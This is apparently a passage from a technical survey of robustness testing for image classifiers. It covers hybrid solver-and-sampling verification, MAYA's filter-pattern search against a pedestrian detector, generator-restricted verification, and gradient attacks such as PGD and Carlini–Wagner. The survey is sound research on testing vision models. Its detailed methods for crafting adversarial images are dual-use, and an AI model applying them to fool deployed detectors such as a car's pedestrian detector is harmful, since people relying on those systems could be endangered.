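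This kind of testing avoids the false alarm at 4.99 and 5.01, since two correct programs put the dividing line in the same place. It would almost certainly miss the bug with a 32-bit trigger, because ordinary data sets hardly ever contain the trigger value. It would also miss any bug that all the toolkits share. The solver-based search can find the rare trigger, but it can't check whether a program's random results have the right distribution.

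### Sampling some values and solving for the rest

One way to combine the solver and the statistical test is to sample some of the unknowns at random and leave the rest to the solver. *SReach*, by Wang, Zuliani and colleagues, does this for hybrid systems, which combine smooth change with sudden switches. In a heating system, for example, the temperature drifts and the thermostat turns the heater on or off.

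The tester describes the system, gives a probability distribution for each uncertain parameter, and names a region, such as "too hot". The program SReach then does the following:

1. It draws a value for every uncertain parameter.
2. It puts these values into the model, which now contains nothing random.
3. It calls a solver, dReach, to decide whether this model can reach the region within a set number of steps, whatever happens at the choices that the model leaves open.
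4. It counts the answer and applies a statistical test, which either ends the run or sends the program back to step 1.

The tester can choose among several tests, including the SPRT, and can ask for an estimate of the probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

The guarantee depends on both the solver and the test. If the solver answers that a model can't reach the region, this is certain. If it answers yes, the model either reaches the region or would do so after a numerical change no larger than a chosen precision, which was 0.001 in most of the experiments. A single answer can therefore be wrong only if it is yes. The test adds the usual risk of error from sampling only some of the possible parameters.

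When the region is dangerous, false yeses make the result cautious. In one experiment, though, a yes meant that a prostate cancer treatment prevented a relapse, so any false yes would have made the treatment look more effective than it was. The model switches treatment on and off according to the level of a marker in the patient's blood, and six of its parameters vary from patient to patient. With switching levels of 10 and 15, the answer was yes for all 227 sampled patients, and SReach estimated the probability of success at 0.996. With levels of 7 and 11, the estimate was 0.591.

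The figure of 0.996 comes from 227 successes out of 227. The estimate assumes beforehand that all probabilities are equally likely, which turns 227/227 into 228/229, so the figure doesn't mean that one patient in 250 relapsed. The settings allowed an error of 0.01 in either direction at 99% confidence, so the result amounts to "at least 98%".

Each sample requires one solver run. The analysis with levels of 10 and 15 took about 12 minutes per patient and 44 hours in total. The analysis with levels of 7 and 11 used 18 days of processor time and needed 3,628 patients, because estimating a probability near one half takes more samples. For a bouncing ball, each sample took less than a tenth of a second.

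A tester could apply the same division to a classifier by sampling the lighting and solving for the pixel noise. The four-pixel classifier from earlier gives the original picture a score of 0.05. If all the brightness values are multiplied by a random factor c between 0.9 and 1.1, the score becomes 0.65 − 0.6c, so the contrast change alone flips the label when c is above 1.083, which happens 8% of the time. If a solver can also change each pixel by up to 0.005, it can lower the score by another 0.03, and a flip then exists whenever c is above 1.033, or 33% of the time. The 33% is the probability that the lighting allows some pixel change this small to flip the label, which is the more useful figure if an attacker controls the noise but not the lighting.

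### Sampling paths through a program

The solver can also work on the program's branches. Symbolic execution, the technique behind DeepCheck, produces a condition for every path, and the number of inputs that satisfy the condition measures how likely the path is. In *Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*, Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues sample these paths at random and analyze each sampled path exactly.

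Their example is a small program with three inputs, x, y and z, each a whole number from 1 to 1,000. It fails only if all three are 500, which is one case in a billion. The program has five paths:

| Path | Inputs that follow it |
|---|---|
| x is at most 50 | 50,000,000 |
| x is above 50 but isn't 500 | 949,000,000 |
| x is 500, y isn't | 999,000 |
| x and y are 500, z isn't | 999 |
| all three are 500 (failure) | 1 |

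Informed sampling proceeds in rounds:

1. The tool follows the program from the start. At each branch it counts the inputs that would go either way, and picks a side at random in proportion to the counts.
2. After a set number of such runs, it updates its estimate of the failure probability and checks whether it can stop.
3. If not, it removes every path it has seen. It knows exactly how many inputs follow each of them and whether they fail, and it subtracts those inputs from the counts.
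4. It starts the next round on the inputs that remain.

In the first round of the example, the tool will probably find only the path with 949 million inputs. Removing that path raises the chance of entering the branch where x is 500 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 51. Once the tool also removes the path with 50 million inputs, it can only enter that branch. Even with one run per round, it must reach the failure by the fifth round, whereas sampling 20,000 times without removing paths didn't reveal it. The k-means bug with the 32-bit trigger has the same structure. If the trigger is the program's only branch, there are two paths, and the tool reaches the bug by the second round at the latest.

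At any point, the tool gives guaranteed bounds on the true success probability without statistics. If it has proved that paths covering a share s of all inputs succeed and that paths covering a share t fail, the probability is between s and 1 − t. After the first round in the example, the probability is at least 94.9%.

For the inputs that remain, the tool relies on sampling. If it has analyzed a share f of all inputs exactly, its estimate is

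f × (exact success rate) + (1 − f) × (sampled success rate)

Filieri and colleagues average the confidence in the same way. With 95% of the inputs analyzed exactly, the sampling needs only 80% confidence to reach a target of 99%, since 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.99. But this average isn't a confidence level in the usual sense. If the sampling has a 20% chance of missing its tolerance, the resulting error in the combined estimate is 20 times smaller but just as frequent.

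The averaging is riskier when the tool tests a hypothesis instead of estimating. Suppose the tool has analyzed all but a millionth of the inputs and found no failures, but every remaining input fails. The true success rate is then 99.9999%, so a claim that it is at least 99.99999% is false. The formula still counts the whole analyzed part in the claim's favour, because that part satisfies the claim, and gives odds of about a million to one that the claim is true. The exact interval from s to 1 − t doesn't have this weakness.

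The experiments compared informed sampling with plain sampling and with a complete analysis. These are the running times for a tolerance of 0.001, at 99% confidence and with 100 samples per round:

| Program | Complete analysis | Informed sampling | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA software for aborting a launch | 630 s | 42 s | 317 s |
| Mars rover component | 100 s | 168 s | no result after 7 hours |
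| Sorting seven numbers | 947 s | 1,944 s | 307 s |
| Robot in a windy grid | 71 s | 7 s | 1,859 s |

Informed sampling was the fastest method for two of the four programs. In the NASA software, a few paths account for nearly all inputs, and the paths found in the first 100 samples covered more than 99.8% of them. The sorting program has 5,040 equally likely paths, so removing the ones already seen hardly helps, and plain sampling was six times faster than informed sampling. The rover component has only 122 paths, so it was simplest to analyze them all. Informed sampling is most valuable when a complete analysis is impossible. On a larger version of the rover component, ordinary symbolic execution ran out of memory, but informed sampling returned answers within 16 minutes.

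At least one of those answers was wrong. With 1,000 samples per round, the tool accepted the claim that the larger rover component succeeds at least 35% of the time, but with 100 samples per round it analyzed more paths and proved the claim false.

On the small robot grid, the tool rejected a true claim after drawing 100 samples, all of them failures. Filieri and colleagues attribute this to chance, but the robot succeeds only 0.4% of the time, so 100 failures in a row is the most likely outcome, with a probability of about 66%. The tool used a threshold of 100,000, which in theory keeps the rate of wrong results below 1 in 100,000. That bound comes from the Bayesian test and, as with MAYA's uniform prior, holds on average over the prior, not for every program.

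In a neural network, a path would be an activation pattern. The method should work well if a few patterns cover most of a neighbourhood, and poorly if the inputs spread over millions of patterns, as they do over the orderings in the sorting program. Counting also limits the method, because the computation it needs depends on the number of inputs, though not on how many values each input can take. The largest case that Filieri and colleagues describe has 36 inputs, while even a small digit image has 784 pixels.

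### From sampled flips to a proven region

A much simpler hybrid tests sample inputs before running the solver. *PEREGRiNN* (2020), a verifier for ReLU networks, draws random points from the allowed inputs and runs the network on each. If any output is unsafe, the verifier stops, because that point is a counterexample. Otherwise it runs the solver. Recent competition verifiers usually start with a gradient-based search instead of random sampling.

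The clean samples are still useful if the solver later times out, although they don't contribute to a proof. With 300 clean random samples, we can be 95% confident that the flip probability is below 1%.

PARADE, the program that Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced, starts from flips instead and proves that a whole region consists of them. It needs an attack that produces adversarial examples and a verifier that computes linear bounds:

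1. It runs the attack many times and draws the smallest box that contains all the adversarial examples it found.
2. It asks the verifier for a linear lower bound on the score of the wrong label minus the score of any other label. If this bound is positive throughout the box, every picture in the box gets the wrong label, and the program stops.
3. Otherwise it shrinks the box to cut away the part where the bound is lowest, while keeping the box as large as possible.
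4. It returns to step 2 with the smaller box, up to a maximum number of rounds.

The four-pixel classifier can illustrate one round. If we brighten the second pixel by a and darken the third by b, the score is 0.05 − 2a − 2b, so the label flips when a + b is at least 0.025. An attack might find flips at (0.03, 0.005) and (0.005, 0.03). The box around them lets both a and b range from 0.005 to 0.03, but its lowest corner, (0.005, 0.005), has a score of 0.03 and doesn't flip. Raising both lower limits to 0.0125 removes every point that doesn't flip the label. It also removes the two flips that the program started from, which is normal when the region has to be a box.

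For a linear score, one round is enough. In a deep network, the bound is loose, so the program shrinks the box a little, computes a tighter bound for the smaller box, and repeats. PARADE moves each side of the box separately, because Dimitrov and colleagues found that shrinking all sides by the same amount left only small regions. PARADE may fix a few pixels at a single value so that most of the others keep a wide range.

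The method guarantees that every picture in the final box is an adversarial example. The guarantee doesn't cover pictures outside the box, where there may be many more adversarial examples. If the program fails to find a box, the tester learns nothing about the classifier.

On a network for small colour photographs, PARADE found a region with about 10⁵⁷³ adversarial examples in about two minutes. For geometric changes, such as rotations, it found one with about 10⁵⁹⁹ in about 20 minutes. Each picture has 3,072 values, so 10⁵⁷³ examples correspond to an average of only about one and a half choices per value. If every value can move by up to 8 brightness levels either way, the whole neighbourhood contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures, and a random sample would almost certainly miss the region.

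A single adversarial example may depend on rounding errors and stop working on another computer. With a proven region, a tester can avoid this problem by picking a picture well inside the box, where a slight numerical difference won't change the result. Regions also worked significantly better than the individual examples used to build them when Dimitrov and colleagues attacked randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to a picture many times and takes the most common label.

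### Solving on a fitted model

All of these hybrids give the solver an exact description of the system. When there is no such description, a tester can build a substitute from samples. *SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) presents a tool that needs only a table of a system's inputs and outputs. The tool fits a machine-learning model to the table and uses statistical methods to guide SMT and other solvers in exploring the model. The tester can also add stability constraints, which rule out solutions that stop working when their values shift slightly.

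Brauße and colleagues call this a grey-box approach. It would give a solver a model to analyse even when the classifier's weights are secret. But a proof about the fitted model holds for the real system only as far as the model is accurate, and a model fitted to random samples will be least accurate about rare behaviour, such as the bug with the 32-bit trigger. Running the real system can easily confirm a flip that the solver finds, but it can't confirm a proof that no flip exists.

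### A combined bound

When a solver has proved part of a neighbourhood safe, sampling has to deal only with the remainder. Suppose the tester's random perturbations fall in the proven part with probability f, and n independent samples from the remainder produce no flips. With 95% confidence, the flip probability of the whole neighbourhood is then at most

(1 − f) × (1 − 0.05^(1/n))

If the solver has covered 90% of the neighbourhood and the tester draws 300 clean samples from the other 10%, the second factor is about 1% and the bound is about 0.1%. Without the solver, 300 clean samples from the whole neighbourhood would give a bound of about 1%.

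The samples must follow the original distribution within the remainder. The simplest way to do this is to sample from the whole neighbourhood and discard any samples in the proven part. The tester must also fix the proven part before sampling, because choosing a region to leave out known flips, without a proof, would make the bound meaningless.

The solver saves little work in this case. To get 300 samples from the remaining 10%, the tester makes about 3,000 draws and discards about 2,700. Running the classifier on all 3,000 and finding no flips would give practically the same bound of 0.1% without a solver, so the proof saves only about 2,700 runs. At MAYA's speed of about five pictures per second, those runs take nine minutes, and a proof that takes longer isn't worth having for this purpose. The solver saves far more when it covers nearly everything. If it leaves out only one part in a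 million, and the tester can draw from that part directly, 300 samples with no flips put the flip probability below 1 in 100 million. Reaching that bound without the solver would take about 300 million samples.

If the remainder does contain flips, the tester can estimate their probability instead. Mangal and colleagues' 2019 paper gives an algorithm for this. It first uses abstract interpretation, which runs a network on whole sets of values at once, to find every region where the network might violate the robustness condition. Because this analysis is approximate, the regions also include inputs that don't violate the condition. The algorithm then uses importance sampling, which draws more samples from these regions and corrects for the oversampling when calculating the estimate. If the suspect regions hold 0.5% of the probability and 30 of 200 samples from them are violations, the estimate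 is 0.005 × 0.15, or 0.075%. With plain sampling, it would take about 40,000 samples to find 30 violations.

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) credits Mangal and colleagues with introducing probabilistic verification. According to the survey, such methods are appealing because a tester who tolerates a small probability of error can vouch for a larger region.

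A solver's contribution to such a bound depends on the shape of the region it proves safe. A proof for a smaller radius adds almost nothing to the bound. In a digit image of 784 pixels, a box 99% as wide as the neighbourhood contains only about 0.04% of its volume, because the volume is multiplied by 0.99 once for each pixel.

A linear bound can do far better, even when the verifier's proof has failed. Suppose a verifier shows that the chosen label's score leads the others by at least 0.5 on the original digit, and that moving any pixel to its limit reduces this lead by at most 0.001. All 784 pixels together could reduce it by 0.784, so the verifier can't rule out a flip. But if the pixels change independently at random, their effects mostly cancel out. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that they reduce the lead by 0.5 or more is below 1 in 10⁶⁹, which bounds the flip probability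 without any sampling. In deep networks the linear bound is often too loose for this, and may not even guarantee a positive lead for the unaltered picture. The tester then has to split the neighbourhood into smaller pieces, compute a bound for each, and sample only from those where the bounds still fail.

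## Choosing perturbations from learned image patterns

A search can also save work by trying better changes. The 2016 search for frames that fool OpenCV's human detector altered individual bits, and most such changes barely affect the detector. In 2017 Raj and colleagues, at the University of Central Florida and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, instead used small patterns taken from a neural network. Their program, MAYA, flipped the detector's answer after about 500 to 1,400 tries on pictures where changing pixels took 18,000 or more.

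### Why single pixels are slow

OpenCV's detector uses a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). It measures how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, then adds up the strength of the edges in each direction within each small block of the picture. For an ordinary picture this gives about 3 million numbers, which a classifier turns into an answer.

Brightening one pixel barely affects these totals. Suppose a block gets steadily brighter from left to right, and one pixel in it becomes brighter by c. The step up from its left neighbour grows by c, but the step up to its right neighbour shrinks by c, so the row's total stays the same. A pattern 11 pixels high that brightens only its right half by c increases the step across the middle by c in all 11 rows. If the pattern's outer border falls in another block, the first block's total rises by 11c.

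The real calculation has more steps, and Raj and colleagues say only that pixel changes don't use the structure of an image. But this is probably much of the reason patterns work better.

### The search loop

The first layer of a convolutional network compares every part of a picture with a set of small templates, called filters. After training, many filters look like edges, stripes or blobs of colour. MAYA's patterns come from a network trained with the deep-learning software Caffe on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels with three colour values per pixel. To turn each filter into a perturbation pattern that MAYA can add to a picture, Raj and colleagues rescaled its values to run from 0 to a small constant.

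The user supplies a picture, a detector and a limit on the Type I error. MAYA then works roughly like this:

1. It adds a pattern to the picture.
2. It saves the result as an image file, loads the file and runs the detector on it.
3. If the answer has changed, it returns the picture and stops.
4. If not, it compares the picture's fitness, a measure of how close it is to the decision boundary, with that of earlier pictures, and uses this to guide the search.
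5. It stops if the statistical test has seen enough clean samples, and otherwise goes back to step 1.

For the ImageNet classifier, the fitness is the gap between the two highest scores. If a dog picture scores 0.70 for "Rottweiler" and 0.10 for the next label, the gap is 0.60. A pattern that changes these scores to 0.65 and 0.14 narrows the gap to 0.51, which is progress even though the label stays the same.

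Raj and colleagues don't specify a fitness measure for the human detector, where they place each pattern, or whether patterns accumulate from one try to the next. Accumulation matters because the small constant limits each pattern but not the total change from several. They say the original and altered pictures look remarkably similar but don't report a distance between them.

MAYA keeps the statistical test from the 2016 method but has no constraint solver, so it needs only the detector's outputs.

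### Fewer tries at the same speed

Raj and colleagues compared patterns with pixel changes on five pictures of people:

| Picture | Pixel changes | Time | Patterns | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,806 | 7,843 s | 1,055 | 210 s | 37 |
| 2 | over 50,000 | over 9,865 s | 914 | 181 s | over 55 |
| 3 | 34,249 | 6,726 s | 1,385 | 274 s | 25 |
| 4 | 18,180 | 3,532 s | 479 | 96 s | 37 |
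| 5 | 36,295 | 7,140 s | 856 | 171 s | 42 |

Each try took about 0.2 seconds with either method, so the gain came entirely from needing fewer tries. The pixel search had found no flip on the second picture after 50,000 tries, so 55 is a minimum.

Luck is a poor explanation for these ratios, even though search times depend heavily on it and each method has only one time per picture. If both methods needed the same number of tries on average, and every try had the same chance of success, five ratios this large would occur about once in 100 million such comparisons.

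When Raj and colleagues used random matrices in place of single-pixel changes, the search took at least 30 minutes on these pictures and sometimes more than two hours, so spreading the changes over more pixels isn't enough to make the search fast. The patterns' structure evidently helps, but it is less clear that they have to come from a trained network. A comparison with plain stripes or squares would have tested that.

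On pictures from the MIT pedestrian database, MAYA took between 1 second and about 8.5 minutes to find a flip. It also flipped the ImageNet classifier's answer on all three pictures that Raj and colleagues show, taking 4,303 seconds for a Rottweiler, 497 for a tabby cat and 360 for a rocking chair. These three runs used a different computer, and there are no pixel searches to compare them with. The patterns also seem to come from the network being tested, so this test was less independent than the one on the human detector.

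Later that year, Raj, Jha and colleagues tried filter patterns on a simulated self-driving car as well (*Testing Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Using Fuzzing Features From Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2017). The patterns, taken from an unrelated network, caused failures in both OpenCV's pedestrian detector and the network that drove the car.

### More tries than the test allows

With MAYA's settings, the SPRT should stop after about 1,146 clean samples. If every try counts as a sample, that takes less than four minutes on the human detector. But the third pattern search ran for 1,385 tries, and the pixel searches ran for 16 to 44 times that limit. The slowest search on the MIT pictures took 8.5 minutes, enough for about 2,500 tries at the same speed, so it probably passed the limit too.

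Raj and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They may have switched the test off for the comparison so that each search could continue until it found a flip, and the round figure of 50,000 looks like a separate limit. Alternatively, one sample may cover several tries, but the longest pixel search would then need at least 44 tries per sample to stay within 1,146 samples. Their paper on SATYA gives the full algorithm, which counts each classified picture as one sample, but they give no such listing for MAYA.

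If MAYA had applied the test to every try, it would have stopped all five pixel searches and one pattern search without a flip and reported that the detector is more than 99% correct. As far as one can tell from a single flip per search, that report would have been true. One flip in 18,180 tries gives an estimated accuracy above 99.99% under pixel changes, and one in 1,385 gives 99.9%.

The test is therefore a poor rule for deciding when to stop searching for a flip. If about one in 1,385 independent tries produces a flip, a 99% chance of finding one requires about 6,400 tries, or 21 minutes at MAYA's speed.

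### Saved files and printed pictures

A search program may produce pictures that no camera could record, such as ones with fractional brightness levels. MAYA avoids this by saving each altered picture and reloading it before the detector runs, so every flip it reports occurs on an ordinary image file.

When Raj and colleagues printed an altered picture at 600 dots per inch and scanned it at the same resolution, it no longer fooled the vision system.

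This isn't surprising for a search that stops at the first flip, because the picture it returns lies barely past the decision boundary. In the four-pixel example, change B lowers the score to −0.01, and "person" requires a score above zero. If a scanner then reads the third pixel 0.006 too bright, about one and a half levels out of 255, the score rises to 0.002 and the answer is "person" again. A search that continued well past the boundary might produce pictures that are more likely to stay misclassified after printing and scanning. Raj and colleagues tried one printer and one scanner and don't report how many pictures they printed, so their result doesn't rule this out.

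An attacker who can edit files before the detector reads them doesn't need to print them. But a car's detector gets its images from the car's own camera, so the printing result is a good reason to doubt that these particular flips would occur there. Raj and colleagues proposed looking next for images that a camera could capture, using generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images.

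### Restricting the search to learned pictures

MAYA's patterns come from a network that learned from photographs, but nothing keeps the altered picture realistic. A method called DFV instead applies the learned restriction to the whole picture. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) presented it for use with existing verifiers and with falsifiers, which search for violations of a rule but can't prove there are none.

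DFV starts by training a generative model on pictures like those the classifier learned from. The usual choice is a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder that turns the code back into a picture. DFV keeps only the decoder, M, and attaches it to the front of the network under test, N. It then asks whether a rule holds for

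N(M(z)), for every code z whose entries all lie between −c and c

Together, M and N form a longer network, so existing tools can handle them in principle. The tools search over codes instead of pixels, and any violation they find corresponds to an image the decoder can produce.

Toledo and colleagues tested a clothing classifier on 20 rules, such as "if the answer is sneaker, sandal must score higher than shirt". These rules apply to all inputs, not just those near one picture, so an unrestricted tool can return pure noise. The four falsifiers did return noise, and the three verifiers did little better. With DFV, the tools found fewer violations, but many were recognizable boots, trousers or sandals. In five runs on each rule, the best falsifier found 71 violations with DFV and 85 without it. One verifier also completed 25 proofs, counting repeated runs, when the decoder was placed in front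 of the classifier.

To measure realism, Toledo and colleagues had a larger autoencoder reconstruct each picture and scored how well the reconstructions matched it. The median score was below 0.1 without DFV and above 0.6 with it. But the DFV pictures tended to score higher than the median for real photographs of clothing. The score apparently reflects how much a picture looks like an autoencoder's output, which isn't quite the same as how real it looks.

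The method also worked with DroNet, a network of more than 475,000 units that steers a drone from camera images. Toledo and colleagues had to leave out the verifiers because they couldn't handle networks of this size. Without a generative model, a gradient-based falsifier found violations of all ten rules in each of five runs. With an autoencoder it found 28 violations of six rules, and with a GAN it found 9 violations of two. The autoencoder's images were blurry, while the GAN's had sharper lines but fewer recognizable road features.

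Finding no violation could mean that the network obeys the rule on realistic pictures, or that the generative model can't draw the pictures that break it. The clothing decoder used codes of only two numbers, so its proofs cover a very small part of the possible clothing pictures. Longer codes cover more variety, but they make the limit c harder to interpret. Codes follow a normal distribution, so c = 3 would include 99.5% of two-number codes but only about 25% of 512-number codes, the length used in the DroNet models.

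*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes a related approach, building generative models into the conditions that a verifier checks, and is also limited by the quality of those models. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the tester can inspect the image to see which network is at fault. The classifier is wrong if it labels a clear image of a sandal "shirt", but a shapeless smear means that the generative model needs more training. A successful proof produces no image, so the tester cannot use it to find out what the generative model leaves out.

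Verification competitions now include generators too. In one group of tasks that Ladner and colleagues describe, one network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must check whether the estimate always stays close to the requested distance. If it doesn't, the error could come from either network.

### Searching inside image generators

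Other recent methods use the generator only to search and don't provide proofs. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) introduces LATTE, which starts from a real picture, say an 8, and computes its code. It moves the code a set distance towards the code of a picture with a different label, such as a 9, and decodes the result. If the classifier's answer changes, LATTE counts a failure. It needs only the classifier's answers and makes one test picture for each pair of real pictures.

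A large enough step will turn the 8 into a real 9, so the same-answer rule can raise false alarms here too. Duan and colleagues treat the failures as signs of an unstable decision rather than definite errors.

People can judge how often these changes also alter the right answer. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) generated pictures with a GAN and mixed their latent codes with those of other classes until a classifier's answer flipped. The pictures also had to pass automatic similarity checks. Two people then judged whether 25 of the flipped pictures for each setting were still valid examples of their original class. For handwritten digits, they accepted only 11 of the 25, so more than half of the apparent failures were doubtful.

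The acceptance rate improved when Merabishvili and colleagues pulled each code w towards the average code w̄ before the search:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 0.6, which moves a code 40% of the way to the average, the two judges accepted 20 of 25 digits. For small colour photographs, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17. The pictures also become less varied, because they all move closer to a typical one. These figures are rough, with 25 pictures per setting, but they show that a realistic generator and a similarity check don't guarantee a valid test.

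*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, which changes one feature of a generated picture at a time, such as eyebrow shape or lighting. A vision-language model then labels the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. In a test on two eyeglasses classifiers, both more than 99% accurate, Detect collected the changes that cut a classifier's score by at least 40%. Of these, 86 of 415 were labeled irrelevant for one classifier and 113 of 168 for the other. For a car detector, the irrelevant features included contrast and a bronze tint. A MAYA pattern can show that a detector fails, but it has no everyday description like these to help a developer find the cause.

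These searches are harder with object detectors, because a detector can return thousands of candidate objects for a single picture, while an optimizer needs one number to improve. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), which also aims for realistic failures, therefore covers only detectors that find and label objects in a single stage.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent counterpart to MAYA's loop. A diffusion model builds a picture by removing noise in many small steps. The attack converts a photograph into a partly noisy code, from which the model rebuilds the picture. Between steps, the attack tries small changes to the code, queries the classifier and uses the scores to favour the strongest wrong label. MAYA's fitness measure also depends on that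 label's score. The attack used at most 720 queries per picture. Eleven image classifiers labelled an average of 12.1% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 17.7% under the strongest rival attack that worked through a substitute model.

The attack can also direct the diffusion model to draw the runner-up class. This reduced accuracy by a further 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the search method, but it can add visible features of the wrong class to the picture. A gentler version searches for a small change to the original text prompt instead, with little loss of image quality. None of the versions limits how much the pixels can change overall, so a successful attack doesn't show that a flip exists within any stated radius. The image quality measure compares whole sets of pictures, so it can't show that each altered picture still deserves its original label.

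## Comparison with gradient-based search

A tester who has a neural network's weights can use backpropagation to compute the slope of a score for every pixel at once. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many pixels the picture has. Attacks that follow these slopes can flip an ordinary classifier's answer in under a second, but they can't show that no flip exists.

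### Four update rules

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. It needs a radius ε and a loss L(x), a number that rises as the network's score for the correct label falls:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For the four-pixel classifier, a step of 0.01 gives change B. Goodfellow and colleagues note that for a linear classifier with two labels, no other change within the radius raises the loss more.

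In a neural network, the slopes can change as the input moves, so a long step can miss the inputs that flip the label. In the one-input network from the section on solvers, y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.3, the region with label B runs from x = 0.3 to x = 0.7. A step of 0.6 from x = 0.2 lands at x = 0.8 and skips the whole region.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps of size α:

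xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here Π moves any pixel that has left the neighbourhood back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the search at a random point in the neighbourhood and can repeat it from several such points. The total number of gradients computed is the number of steps per start times the number of starts.

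DeepFool has no fixed radius and looks for the nearest flip. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the score m as linear around the current picture and jump to the point where it would reach zero:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − m(xₜ) · ∇m(xₜ) / ‖∇m(xₜ)‖²

On the four-pixel classifier, one DeepFool jump gives (0.195, 0.51, 0.49, 0.805), the nearest picture on the boundary. Making the total change 2% larger moves the picture across the boundary. With more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to each label's boundary and jumps to the closest, which requires one gradient per label in every round. It usually takes fewer than three rounds, but the change it finds isn't always the smallest that flips the answer.

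The Carlini–Wagner attack balances the size of the change against progress towards a chosen wrong label:

minimize ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The function f is the amount by which the chosen label's score is below the highest other score, or zero if it isn't below. For the four-pixel classifier, f equals m whenever m is positive. With c = 0.005, the sum is lowest when m has fallen only to 0.025, so the label stays the same. With c = 0.01, the sum is lowest on the boundary, at the smallest flip distance of 0.0158.

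Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 gradients per starting point. They used 10,000 steps per round for completeness, although 1,000 came within 5% of the best result 92% of the time.

### What extra gradients buy

One gradient is enough to defeat an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier that was 99.2% accurate, and the fast gradient sign method cut this to 6.4% with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They then trained a network on PGD's adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training, and attacked it at the same radius:

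| Search | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 98.8% |
| One step | 1 | 95.6% |
| 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The accuracy was still falling slowly at 2,000 gradients. A tester who stopped after one step would have counted fewer than half of the flips that the longest search found.

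Methods that compute more gradients also find smaller changes that flip the answer. On CaffeNet, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.27% of the picture's L2 norm, compared with 3.5% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took about half a second per picture, and the fast gradient sign method took about a twentieth of a second. The comparison of sizes is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one step size for all pictures, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and many of those pictures would have flipped with a smaller step.

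On Inception v3, the Carlini–Wagner attack found smaller changes than DeepFool, with an average L2 distance of 0.32 compared with 0.91. It was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

The Carlini–Wagner attack's extra work gains little over the one-step method when any wrong label will do. On Inception v3, both methods found flips with an average L-infinity change of 0.004. When the target was a wrong label chosen at random, the one-step method reached it on only 2% of pictures, while the Carlini–Wagner attack reached it on all of them, with an average change of 0.006.

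### When the slope is zero

At x = −0.1, both units of the one-input network are off and y stays at 0.3, so the slope is zero. The fast gradient sign method and PGD leave x unchanged, and DeepFool's formula divides by zero. The flat stretch doesn't affect a solver. Given a radius of 0.5, it examines the case where the second unit is on and finds the flip at x = 0.3.

The usual fix is to start the gradient search from random points. With a radius of 0.5, the neighbourhood runs from −0.6 to 0.4. The gradient leads to the flipped region from any point above zero, so a random start succeeds 40% of the time. At least one of five starts succeeds about 92% of the time, since 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. Random sampling without gradients succeeds only when a draw lands between 0.3 and 0.4, which happens 10% of the time. At least one of five draws succeeds about 41% of the time.

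This reply weakens as the number of inputs grows. If a flip required each of ten inputs to start in the right 40% of its range, a random start would succeed about once in 9,500 tries.

Gradient search may work better than that on real networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, but acknowledge that there may be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods don't find.

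### Attacks measured against proven optima

A solver can test that conjecture, because it finds the smallest flip whether or not the gradient leads there. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to check the Carlini–Wagner attack on two digit classifiers with fewer than 100 hidden units, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They measured distance by L-infinity and by L1, the sum of the changes to all pixels. They tried to turn each of ten images into the nine other digits, which gave 90 tasks per network and distance.

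| Training and distance | Tasks finished by the solver | Average flip from the attack | Average proven smallest flip | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

For the ordinary network with L1, the solver finished only 6 tasks, too few to draw a conclusion. The tasks that finished may also differ from those that timed out, so the gaps may not be typical even of these small networks.

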